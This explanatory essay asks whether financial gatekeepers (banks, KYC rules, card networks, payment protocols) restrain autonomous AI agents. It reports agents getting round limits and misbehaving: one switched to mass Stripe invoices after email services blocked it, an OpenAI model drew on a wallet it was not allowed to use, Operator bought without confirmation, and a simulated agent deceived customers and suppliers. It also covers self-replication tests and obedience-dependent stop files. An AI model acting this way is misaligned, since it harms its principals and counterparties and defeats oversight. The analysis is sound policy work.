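# Do the people who control money act as a check on autonomous AI agents?

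## In what sense do people who control money oversee AI agents?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each step. Companies now sell agents that browse the web, write and run software, and handle routine office work, and some agents spend money. An agent that buys and sells needs an account, a means of payment, and sometimes credit or investment. Banks, card companies, lenders and investors decide who gets these things, and they developed their rules and habits for human customers and companies run by people.

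AI agents cannot easily meet requirements that assume a person, so they depend on human decisions to take part in the economy. The claim examined here is that the people who make those decisions may therefore restrain agents, even though nobody gave them that task. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, gives some support for the dependence, arguing that current agents have no legal identity of their own, cannot hold assets and cannot receive payments directly. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) cites a description of this inability to transact as a "huge limiting factor", and also lists payment companies' products that would remove it. It is less clear whether dependence amounts to restraint, because the people agents depend on may care only about being paid.

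### Agents, principals and gatekeepers

Definitions of an AI agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products, each of which had to work with little oversight (autonomy), break a broad aim into steps (goal complexity), change things through tools instead of only conversing (interaction with its environment), and cope with vague instructions and new tasks (generality). *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades autonomy in financial matters from 0 to 3. At level 0 the agent only gives advice. At level 1 it carries out types of transaction that people approved beforehand. At level 2 it transacts within a policy and people review the results periodically. At level 3 people set only broad goals and constraints. Outside restraint matters most at levels 2 and 3, where the agent's own user no longer looks at each payment.

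The principal, a term from the law of agency, is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts and who is legally responsible for it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that a legal agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that the principal must remain able to assess the agent's work, give instructions and end the arrangement. This model fits software only loosely, because both parties to a legal agency consent to it and because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, the law and the economic theory of agency developed around human agents.

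Capital allocation means deciding who receives investment, credit and access to payments. These decisions have long involved some supervision. Levine's *Financial Development and Economic Growth* lists researching firms and their managers, and exerting control over them, among a financial system's contributions to an economy. Access to payments is included here because an agent has little use for money it cannot spend. Payment processors, the firms that carry payments between a buyer's and a seller's financial institutions, can refuse to carry them.

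Some of these firms occupy a chokepoint, a place in a network that many transactions must pass through and where a few institutions can watch or block them. In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) use the term "chokepoint effect" for the way states deny adversaries access to a network. In 2012, according to Lawfare, the United States and Europe coerced SWIFT, the system that banks use to arrange international transfers, into cutting off Iranian banks. That required governments to decide to act, so the existence of a chokepoint does not show that anyone will use it against an AI agent.

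### Three arrangements

How much a bank or lender can do depends on who, if anyone, stands behind the agent.

A delegated agent spends its principal's money within limits the principal has set. For example, a household might give a shopping agent a card and let it spend up to $80 a week on groceries. Agents do not always respect such limits. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton describes how a journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation.

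An agent-run company is a legal entity that a person or another company owns and an AI agent manages day to day. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) describes the Andon Café in Stockholm, where an agent hires staff and orders stock in an experiment that the start-up Andon Labs set up and funded. People remain more involved than the term "agent-run" suggests. At Andon Labs' agent-run shop in San Francisco, the two founders signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports on a draft law that would let AI agents serve as the legally recognised managers of a new type of company, under state supervision. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced it in the state legislature.

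An ownerless agent holds or controls money, but no person is able or willing to direct it. For example, a trading agent on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party runs) may keep trading after the only person with its keys has died. Hu and Fangting (2026) explore this possibility in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design. An agent can also become ownerless if its owner loses the keys or belongs to an online collective whose members drift away. The scenario is fictional, but Hu and Fangting point to a real project from 2024, Spore.fun, whose agents hold their own wallets and issue tokens to cover their running costs.

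An agent with a wallet is not necessarily ownerless. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) stresses that operators can still shut down the models and servers the agent relies on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that depend on a sponsor's resources from self-funding agents, whose expected revenue at least covers the cost of computing, tools, transactions and failed attempts. Even a self-funding agent stops if its only host switches it off. The power to shut an agent down is different from the power to direct it, so a host may be able to stop an agent that has no owner.

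A bank can examine the principal behind a delegated agent or an agent-run company, but an ownerless agent has none. This makes it hard for the agent to get ordinary banking, but it also leaves nobody to pursue if the agent does harm without using a bank.

### When a financing decision works as a brake

A decision about financing or access restrains an AI agent when the agent needs the money or access, someone can refuse it, the decision depends on how the agent behaves, and the agent cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and many decisions about money restrain no one.

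An agent doesn't need outside money when its owner funds it generously. The Andon Café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of more than $21,000. By 11 May it had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of the budget left, mostly because of one-time setup costs. A cautious lender might well have turned it down, but the agent had no reason to approach one, so Andon Labs was the only financier whose opinion mattered.

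In other cases nobody is in a position to refuse. An agent that creates a cryptocurrency wallet does not apply to anyone for it. As Qu and colleagues explain, control over the funds rests on possession of a cryptographic key, with no verified human identity attached, and nobody can disable the wallet at the level of the network's own rules. (The issuer of a particular token may still be able to freeze that token, which is a different decision.)

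Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent's ability to bill people through the payment processor Stripe did not depend on whether it had done anything to earn the money. The researchers gave each of seven agents $300, a bank account, a Stripe account and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. One agent, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 model, sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for unsolicited work. Its email services, which had no financial role, had already limited or blocked it for sending too many messages, so it switched to invoices, which Stripe emails to customers itself. The researchers halted the run and voided the invoices after recipients complained; they mention no action by Stripe. This is weak evidence about Stripe's controls in general, because the run was short and the agents earned nothing from customers,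 so there were no disputed payments to prompt a review.

Finally, refusing an agent funds achieves little if it can get them elsewhere. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model failed to obtain free tokens for testing a trading app and paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real-world value.

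These conditions are matters of degree, and they apply to a particular decision about a particular agent. For example, a bank's refusal to open an account might stop a delegated agent whose owner has no other bank, but have no effect on an ownerless agent that already earns and spends in cryptocurrency.

### An online shop

Suppose an agent runs a small online shop selling kitchen tools. The owner registers a company, puts in $5,000 and tells the agent to grow the business. After a few weeks, the agent needs a card to pay suppliers and a seller's account to take customers' payments. Later it seeks a $20,000 loan to buy stock, and then an outside investor. The table below lists who has to agree at each point and what they would ordinarily look at.

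| What the shop needs | Who must say yes | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 to start | The owner | Whether the venture is worth the money, and how far to trust the agent with it |
| A registered company | A public registry | Whether the forms are complete and the fee has arrived |
| A bank account | A bank | Who owns and controls the company, and where its money comes from |
| A card | A card issuer | The owner's or company's identity and credit record; later, unusual purchases |
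| A seller's account | A payment processor | What the shop sells and who owns it; later, refunds, fraud and disputed payments |
| A $20,000 loan | A lender | Sales, cash flow, existing debts, and often a personal guarantee from the owner |
| Outside investment | An investor, and the owner, who gives up a share | Expected growth and return, and who will control the company |

In small real experiments, people have already given agents accounts, money and cards. Each of the seven agents in the invoicing experiment had a seller's account with Stripe. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the researchers gave an agent a checking account holding $250 and a virtual Visa card worth $100. Running Unattended, a website with AI-generated text about a business that an agent operates, describes a similar start, in which a human set up the accounts, handed over a prepaid card and stepped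 back. The site also lists what limits the agent. In the cloud, its stop file works only if the agent obeys it, whereas the $100 on the card and the narrow access keys limit the agent even if it doesn't cooperate. This is one small, self-described case, but it illustrates why limiting an agent's money is attractive.

At most points in the table, the person deciding looks at the owner and hardly at the agent. Two owners with identical credit records would probably get the same card, even if one had a careful agent and the other a reckless one. Institutions see the effects of the agent's conduct later, through refunds, disputes and missed payments. The owner is better placed to check the agent than any of the institutions, because the owner can watch it directly and decline to sign the next application. But the owner also has the most to gain from the shop's growth, which may be a reason not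 to look too closely.

Financiers would also notice some kinds of misconduct much more easily than others. In an earlier vending machine simulation by Andon Labs, Brooks reports, the agent promised customers refunds that it never issued and gave suppliers false information about competitors' prices to gain leverage. If the shop's agent did both, customers would dispute their payments over the missing refunds, and the processor would see the disputes. The false price information would tend to lower the shop's costs, so a lender reading the accounts would see a healthier margin and might consider the shop a better borrower.

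### How this differs from planned oversight

Developers test models before release and monitor them in use, and regulators may require a licence, to find out whether a system could cause harm and to prevent it. A lender wants to know whether the borrower will repay. Suppose the shop must pay back $22,400 after a year on its $20,000 loan, and the lender needs to recover $21,000 on average to cover its own costs. If the lender would get nothing after a default, it should lend only if it thinks the chance of repayment is at least about 94%. If the owner's guarantee would bring in $10,000 after a default, a chance of about 89% is enough. If the guarantee would bring in the full $21,000, the lender has no financial reason to learn anything about the agent. Harm to customers, suppliers or strangers affects the lender's calculation only if it makes repayment less likely.

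Lenders sometimes have a financial reason to guard against fraud, because it leads to lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Financial firms also have some legal duties that go beyond their own profit. Denton notes that rules on money laundering, customer identity and sanctions already oblige banks, card networks and exchanges to monitor and restrict illegal flows. But an agent could comply with all of these rules while deceiving its suppliers or ignoring its owner's instructions.

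Developers and banks also differ in what they can see and correct. A developer can study how a model behaves across many tasks, and a fix to the model can reach every business that uses it. A bank sees mainly its own customers' payments, though it continues to see them long after the release tests are over. If it turns down one shop, the same model continues to run the others.

Planned oversight also has gaps, at least in what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 products as of the end of 2025 and found no public information in 135 of 240 safety-related fields. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations specific to the agent. Developers may test more than they publish, but outsiders cannot rely on tests they cannot read. These gaps make the accidental check that financial access provides more valuable, and Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, proposes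 using financial access to govern agents deliberately. As long as the check remains accidental, nobody has a duty to maintain it. A card company can simplify sign-up for agents to improve its product without considering whether the old procedure was holding anything back, whereas a regulator who drops a licence requirement has to account for the decision.

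## Can an AI agent open a bank account, and where must a person still appear?

An AI agent can now complete most of an application for a US business bank account, but it cannot be the customer. The account belongs to a company or a person, and the bank has to identify at least one person behind a company. These checks, called KYC ("know your customer"), establish who a customer is and, for a company, who owns and controls it. Governments imposed them to make money laundering harder, so whether they also restrain an AI agent depends largely on what the identified person does afterwards.

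### From registration to an open account

Suppose the owner of the kitchen shop described earlier asks an agent to get the shop a bank account. The shop must first exist as a legal entity, often a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners normally risk only the money they have put into it. To form an LLC, someone files a short document with a state office and pays a fee. The owners may also write an operating agreement, which states each owner's share and who may sign for the company. *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) notes that some states do not require this agreement if the LLC has only one owner. Arvanaghi runs Meow, a firm that offers business accounts through partner banks, and Meow requires the agreement because it shows who may open an account. An agent can draft both the state filing and the operating agreement.

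The company then needs an Employer Identification Number (EIN), its federal tax number. The online application takes about 15 minutes. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) explains that the form, SS-4, requires a "responsible party", who must be a natural person with a taxpayer number and ultimate effective control over the company. An agent has no taxpayer number. An owner who leaves the daily business to an agent can still qualify, because the owner can replace the agent or close the shop.

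The bank's customer is the company, so the bank must check that the company is what it claims to be. According to Synctera, which supplies software to banks, the bank must reasonably believe that it knows the customer's true identity. Arvanaghi says that in practice this means providing the tax authority's letter with the EIN, the registration document, the operating agreement, a business email address, photo identification for everyone who may sign for the account, and details of the owners.

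The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that deals with money laundering, sets out the rules on owners in *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026). A bank must identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it, such as a senior manager. For each of them, the bank collects a name, address, date of birth and Social Security number or equivalent. If five people own a fifth of the shop each, nobody reaches the ownership threshold, but the bank must still identify someone who controls the company.

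An agent-run company's AI may do everything a manager ordinarily does, but only an individual can be named on the form as the controlling person. Even if Delaware passed its draft law on companies managed by AI, this federal rule would still require a human. The company therefore names its owner or someone else with authority to direct it, whether or not that person uses the authority. The record correctly identifies who is responsible but contains little information about who makes the decisions.

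Some banks ask for more than the minimum. Chase's *Get ready to open your business checking account* asks for details of everyone who owns 10% or more, and lets an LLC apply online only if it has a single member or manager and one authorised representative. A company that belongs to another business has to send someone to a branch, and a software agent can't go in person.

### What FinCEN changed in 2025 and 2026

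US banks have had to know who owns the companies they serve only since May 2018. In 2021 Congress added a second record by passing the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN. That record is now largely gone. An interim rule in March 2025 exempted US companies, and the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August that the exemption would be permanent and that FinCEN would delete what US persons had already reported. The rule took effect three days later, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

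FinCEN has also relaxed its rule on when banks must identify a company's owners. Banks previously had to do this every time the company opened an account, even if it opened several on the same day. Under an order of 13 February 2026, they need to do so only when a company first becomes a customer, when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. Banks had argued for years that the repeated checks cost a great deal and added nothing. FinCEN conceded that the checks might produce some useful information, but judged them inconsistent with a risk-based approach. Banks may still identify the owners at every account opening if they choose.

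Under the order, a person no longer has to confirm who is in charge of a company each time its agent opens another account. If the kitchen shop's owner sells the business, the bank's record may stay out of date until something prompts the bank to ask. A fresh check would have caught the sale. But even a fresh check would not reveal that an owner had lost interest and stopped reading the agent's reports, because the bank's record of who owns the company would still be correct.

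On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write this relief into its permanent rules. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026), the proposal would also state expressly that banks may collect additional information about owners to reduce risk, and specify what they must obtain about each one. None of these three changes deals with companies managed by software. WilmerHale's client note *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) connects the proposal with immigration status. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register (FDIC, 2026).

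The United Kingdom has moved in the opposite direction. Its companies report to a public register anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, and at least one director must be a human being. Since November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity with the registrar, Companies House. A person therefore has to prove their identity before the company exists, whereas in the United States the bank is often the first institution to ask for that proof.

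### Meow

Meow, which is not a bank, opened its accounts to AI agents in April 2026. Grasshopper Bank and Cross River Bank hold the accounts. Meow's launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), included KYC among the tasks an agent could complete, and the Miami Herald repeated this. But Meow's own instructions describe the identity check as the one step that requires a human, "by design, not by limitation". The table below combines those instructions with the walk-through in *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent* (Arvanaghi, 2026).

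| Stage | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Registers with a business email address and enters the emailed code | Gives the agent access to the inbox, or copies the code across |
| Company details | Reads the company's papers and fills in the application | Supplies the papers and checks the answers |
| Owners | Enters each owner's role and share | Confirms who the owners are |
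| Legal terms | Passes on a link | Reads and accepts the terms |
| Identity check | Sends a link and later looks up the result | Enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie |
| Payments | Prepares transfers and card purchases | Approves each one, unless the owner has chosen full autonomy |

The identity check takes about five minutes. Another firm, Plaid, runs it and keeps the documents, so the AI model's supplier never receives them. In *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, the investment firm Archetype says it does not expect the Federal Reserve to recognise agents as financial actors in their own right soon. Legally, then, Meow has automated the paperwork for an ordinary company account.

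The last row of the table matters most for oversight. By default, the agent can read the account and request payments, and a person approves or rejects each request. Meow enforces this through the permissions on the agent's access key, so an agent deceived by a fraudulent invoice still cannot send a payment without a person's approval. But an owner who accepts the risk can turn approvals off, and then no person has to review a payment before it is sent. Neither FinCEN's ownership rules nor the identity check covers that choice.

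In late May Meow added company formation. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes how an agent can take its user from registration to a first invoice in one conversation. *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) recommends that an owner with several agents form a separate company for each in most cases, all wholly owned by a parent company. Crawford estimates that this takes about fifteen minutes, although according to the April walk-through, an account is typically ready within 48 hours.

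Crawford argues that giving an agent its own company keeps the books tidier and contains damage. An agent that goes wrong can empty only that company's account, and people who sue over its mistakes can normally reach only that company's assets. The account balance does limit the agent, but the limit on liability works less well for everyone else. If the kitchen shop's company holds $3,000 and its agent causes $20,000 of loss to customers, they may have to share the $3,000 unless a court disregards the separation between the company and its owner. Limited liability also gives the owner less reason to supervise the agent well.

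FinCEN's February order does not exempt these companies from a check, because each new company is a new customer, but the same owner can pass the check each time. If each check takes five minutes, one person could complete it for 50 companies in a little over four hours. Supervising 50 agents would take longer, and the bank has no duty to ask whether the owner intends to supervise them.

### Manfred

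On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, which builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company. JBizNews identifies the company as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio, and reports ClawBank's statement that nobody had directly told the agent to form it. BlockEden.xyz reports that Manfred filled in the tax form online, received the tax number within seconds, opened a federally insured account in the company's name and set up a cryptocurrency wallet, and that no human signed the founding documents. BlockEden.xyz sells blockchain services and bases its account on ClawBank's announcement and press coverage, so it is not independent confirmation. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* presents the achievement as a claim by ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder.

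A person should appear in the records. Conder is the obvious candidate, but the public accounts do not confirm this. BlockEden.xyz reasons that either the tax form named Conder or another person as the responsible party, in which case Manfred does not officially control the company, or the form contained something the tax authority would consider inaccurate. Similarly, the bank either verified a person or made an exception that nobody has explained. ClawBank says only that the company operates within existing US frameworks and that ownership and tax rules apply where required.

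The order of events is also unclear. JBizNews reports that Manfred's manifesto mentioned a bank account before the company was registered. An account that existed before the company could not have been in the company's name at that time, so either there were two accounts or one of the descriptions is wrong. (BlockEden.xyz also raises the Corporate Transparency Act as a legal problem for Manfred. It wasn't one, because the interim rule had exempted US companies more than a year earlier.)

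Manfred most likely did what Meow's agents do, with a person's details where the forms call for a person. This would still be notable automation, but it would not show that an agent can hold an account without a human behind it. In a later ClawBank experiment, two agents reportedly signed a contract on behalf of legal entities. Conder told Unchained that the agents had received a single goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, so in that case, at least, a person had set the aim.

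### Using an account that already exists

Most delegated agents do not need to open an account, because their principal already has one, but they do need the bank's permission to use it. In October 2026, four large US firms refused that permission within a week. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab do not let outside agents move customers' money, and that Schwab was blocking Meta's agent Muse dozens of times a week. Authorised services may still read balances. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) attributes the restrictions to concerns about unauthorised transactions, security and who would bear the losses.

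This refusal is a much firmer obstacle than the identity check, because a verified customer cannot remove it by passing another test. But it blocks careful and reckless agents alike. The banks also have commercial reasons to keep outsiders away, since JPMorgan is building its own automated cash service and Schwab is introducing its own assistant. Bank of America is negotiating liability rules with agent developers, which suggests that the refusal may last only until someone agrees to pay for agents' mistakes. Customers can also switch banks, and Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that what an agent can do depends heavily on the bank.

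In September 2026, Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, introduced Account for Agent, a business account through which an agent can move money under set permissions. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) says an agent can "hold" the account, but the article's published highlights do not identify the legal holder. A business stands behind the agent and can step in. Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity in real time. It is also working with Mastercard and Visa on shared "know your agent" checks (Ant International, 2026). Ant promises to cover the whole loss if a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction.

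Under this guarantee, Ant pays for some of an agent's bad purchases, so it has a reason to find out which agents make them and to limit or exclude those agents. An ordinary bank that has verified the owner has less reason to do this, because it loses little when the agent wastes the owner's money. The guarantee also gives the business less reason to watch its agent for mistakes that Ant will pay for. Ant will probably watch for the losses it insures, and not for harm that the agent does to others.

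### Can an agent pass the identity check itself?

In all of these cases, a person takes or probably took the identity check. Researchers have separately tested whether agents could acquire resources without such help. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself to new computers and keep running there. These include obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's own files out of a secured system, and installing them elsewhere. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tried them on five leading models of the time.

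The best performer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest version of 9. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, but struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks or to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

These scores count a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 50% chance of at least one success in ten has only about a 7% chance on any single attempt, because a 93% chance of failing each attempt gives roughly a 50% chance of failing all ten. A bank would also see the failed attempts, and might well refuse the applicant long before the tenth. The scores therefore probably overstate the models' ability to open real accounts.

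The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% for the best models of 2023 to about 60% in 2025. That figure covers many abilities besides passing identity checks, and the tests took place in simplified, controlled settings. Still, models have improved a good deal since April 2025, so the weakness at KYC checks found then is poor evidence of what current agents cannot do. The Meow and Manfred cases are no better as evidence, because in both the agent left the identity check to a willing person, and so they don't show whether it could have passed alone.

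### When software does the checking

Banks are also automating their side of the process. At Meow, the applicant photographs a document and takes a selfie, and Plaid reports the result. Synctera sells banks a module that verifies customers without documents. The bank still has the duty to know its customer, but FinCEN describes that duty in terms of written procedures reasonably designed to identify and verify owners. Those requirements don't oblige an employee to approve each application, so a bank can let software accept the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to its staff. In a clear case, only the people who wrote the procedures and set the thresholds exercised judgement, perhaps months earlier.

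Bank staff still handle complicated applications. Meow's *How a Cayman Entity Opens a US Business Account* describes an agent that prepares an application in the form the partner bank's compliance team expects, then answers the team's questions from the company's documents. The founder approves sensitive items by text message and reviews the final submission. Meow says this reduces weeks of work to hours. Using an agent also makes it harder for the compliance team to notice when a founder cannot explain the business, because the agent answers in the founder's place and, with the right documents, will usually answer fluently.

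Agents that speed up applications may also leave bank staff with more cases than they can review. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications a month and its software refers 10% of them to staff, who have time for 100. If agents raise the number of applications to 10,000, the software will refer 1,000 at the same rate. The bank can hire more people, make applicants wait, or refer only 1% of cases. Referring fewer cases is the cheapest option, and the bank might choose it without anyone deciding that human review had become less important.

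At an American Banker conference in June 2026, two industry leaders warned that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). More automation at the bank may help with part of this, since software can watch thousands of accounts for unusual patterns, but it does not by itself give the bank a reason to ask what an agent is for.

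### How far account opening restrains an agent

Whether the check can stop an agent depends first on whether the agent needs its own bank account. An agent-run company that pays suppliers and staff in dollars usually does. A delegated agent can often use its principal's account, and some agents can operate with cryptocurrency alone. If an agent does need its own account, a bank can refuse to open one, and every bank that applies the rules properly should refuse an ownerless agent with no human to put forward.

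Requiring a person to appear is a weak barrier for an agent with a willing principal. If one bank turns the principal away, another may accept them, and firms such as Meow now compete to make the process quick. More importantly, the bank does not usually learn which model runs the company, what instructions the agent has, how it behaved in earlier work, or whether anyone can stop it at night.

Conduct can matter after an account is opened, because banks must monitor accounts for suspicious transactions and report them, and they can restrict or close an account that worries them. If an agent does harm that this monitoring misses, the KYC record still identifies a person whom investigators and injured customers can pursue. That may make some owners more careful beforehand, if they expect to risk more than the balance of one small company.

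## Do card networks and payment processors limit what agents can buy?

A card purchase by an AI agent passes through several firms, and almost any of them can stop it, but they mostly stop payments that look fraudulent or exceed a limit. They usually do not know what the owner told the agent to buy, and they have little reason to ask what the purchase is for.

### From instruction to settlement

Suppose the kitchen shop's owner tells the shop's agent to buy $600 of chopping boards, and the agent picks a wholesaler and pays by card. The owner can cap the card's spending beforehand or restrict it to certain kinds of merchant. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate are giving agents corporate cards to pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies.

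The agent's provider, the company that runs its software, can make the agent ask for confirmation before paying or refuse to buy some kinds of goods, and it can close the owner's account. It is usually the only firm with both the owner's instruction and a record of what the agent did with it.

The wholesaler can block automated visitors or cancel the order. If it accepts the order, it sends the card details to its payment processor, which estimates the risk of fraud and may decline the payment. The request then goes through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The network can reject a credential that it or the bank has suspended. The bank checks the available funds and the card's limits, runs its own fraud model, and replies within seconds. It typically sees the merchant, the type of business and the amount, but not the items bought, so $600 of chopping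 boards looks the same to it as $600 of gift cards from the same wholesaler.

Approval reserves the money without moving it. The wholesaler usually claims the payment when it ships the goods, and the issuing bank settles with the wholesaler's bank over the next few days. The owner can dispute the charge for some months afterwards, and if the dispute succeeds, the wholesaler normally has to return the money, which is called a chargeback. The owner can recover the $600 this way but can't undo whatever the agent did with the goods.

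Fraud checks at the processor and the bank work poorly on agents, because for years automation was a sign of fraud. In *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026), Lev Brodsky of the payments firm FinteqHub gives the example of a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a person using the website. This looks suspicious but is routine for an agent. These checks may therefore stop an agent because it is software, even if it is behaving well. A reckless agent that imitates a person's browsing could pass more easily than a careful one that doesn't.

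### A dozen eggs for $31

The egg purchase in Denton's example took place in February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs. He had given it access to his account with the grocery delivery service Instacart, which held his card details. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before buying anything, but it ordered a dozen eggs without asking, for $31 including delivery charges.

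The only control that depended on Fowler's permission was part of the agent's own software, and it failed. No later check was likely to catch the mistake, because the account and card were genuine and $31 is an ordinary amount to spend on groceries. Banks still have this problem. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panelists at a November 2026 conference discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated, since it may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

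A spending limit would have helped only if it was very low. A limit of $80 a week on groceries would still have let the agent buy the eggs, and a limit of $20 would also block most normal grocery orders. Limits keep mistakes small but do not detect them. A card that needed Fowler's approval for each payment, as Meow's accounts do by default, would have worked better, but somebody would then have to review every purchase, which is work people use agents to avoid.

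### Attaching permission to the payment

Payment firms are now trying to send the customer's permission along with the payment, mainly by using tokens and mandates. A token is a substitute for a card number that the network can tie to one agent or merchant and cancel without replacing the card. A mandate is a record of what the customer has allowed, cryptographically signed so that anyone who checks the signature can detect later changes.

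Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, has customers authorize an agent's purchases by signing mandates. A customer who is present for the purchase signs a "cart mandate" that lists the exact items and the price. A customer who wants the agent to buy something later on its own signs an "intent mandate" in advance, which can name permitted merchants and products and set when the permission expires. The merchant and the payment firms can then compare the order with what the customer signed.

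Under such a scheme, Operator would have had no signed permission to buy the eggs, and a merchant that required one would have refused the order. But if Fowler had signed a mandate for "a dozen eggs, up to $40", the same purchase would have passed every check. In AP2's first version, the agent writes the plain-language description of what the customer wants, and the customer confirms it. If the agent misunderstands the request and the customer doesn't notice, the mistaken description can still end up with a valid signature.

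The table compares AP2 with three other schemes, including the Agentic Commerce Protocol that OpenAI and Stripe published.

| Scheme | How it records authority | Limits and withdrawal | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | A card token for the agent; a separate protocol identifies the agent to merchants | The payer sets controls; the network or bank can cancel the token | Live invoice pilot, October 2026 |
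| Mastercard Agent Pay | A card token that the cardholder confirms; a version for machines logs permissions on blockchains | The cardholder's permission sets the limits; the network or bank can cancel the token | Live purchases in Hong Kong; machine version launched June 2026 |
| Google's AP2 | A mandate that the customer signs | Products, merchants and expiry, written into the mandate | Open specification since September 2025 |
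| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | A payment token for one merchant | A maximum amount and an expiry time; revocable before use | Open specification since September 2025 |

FF News describes one of the Mastercard purchases, in which an agent booked a ride to Hong Kong's airport. The cardholder confirmed it with a passkey, a credential stored on a device and typically unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, so a person was still involved at the moment of payment. Mastercard's version for machines relies instead on permissions recorded earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that Mastercard logs these permissions on public blockchains, including Polygon, Solana and Base, so that several parties can verify whether an agent is acting as instructed.

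Visa unveiled a platform called Intelligent Commerce Connect in April 2026 and expected to make it generally available by June, according to Axios' *Visa unveils AI agent payment platform* (2026). Visa says agents can use it to pay with other networks' cards as well as Visa's own. This makes it easier for merchants to sell to agents, but it could also subject more agents' purchases to one firm's controls.

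The protection these schemes give depends on how carefully the customer sets the limits. With a limit of $20 per purchase but none on the total, an agent stuck in a loop could make 50 purchases and spend $1,000. Revoking the agent's permission helps only if someone notices in time, and software can finish 50 purchases before its owner reads the first alert. A cap on total spending is less precise than a detailed mandate, but it works even if nobody is monitoring the agent.

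### What the know-your-agent trials check

A valid token or mandate offers little protection if a thief's software can present it. Know-your-agent checks are meant to establish which agent is asking to pay, whom it belongs to and who authorised it. *‘Know your agent’* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, raised these questions at a conference in September. Ant International is working with Mastercard and Visa, through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank, to let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise one another's trusted agents.

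Hong Kong's regulators have made agents the focus of a supervised testing programme. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* (27 August 2026) reports that they selected 36 projects from nearly 100 proposals, involving 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners. The projects cover opening accounts, payments and insurance claims, and some will examine whether one AI system can oversee another's actions. Technical trials were due to start later that year, so the announcement contains no results.

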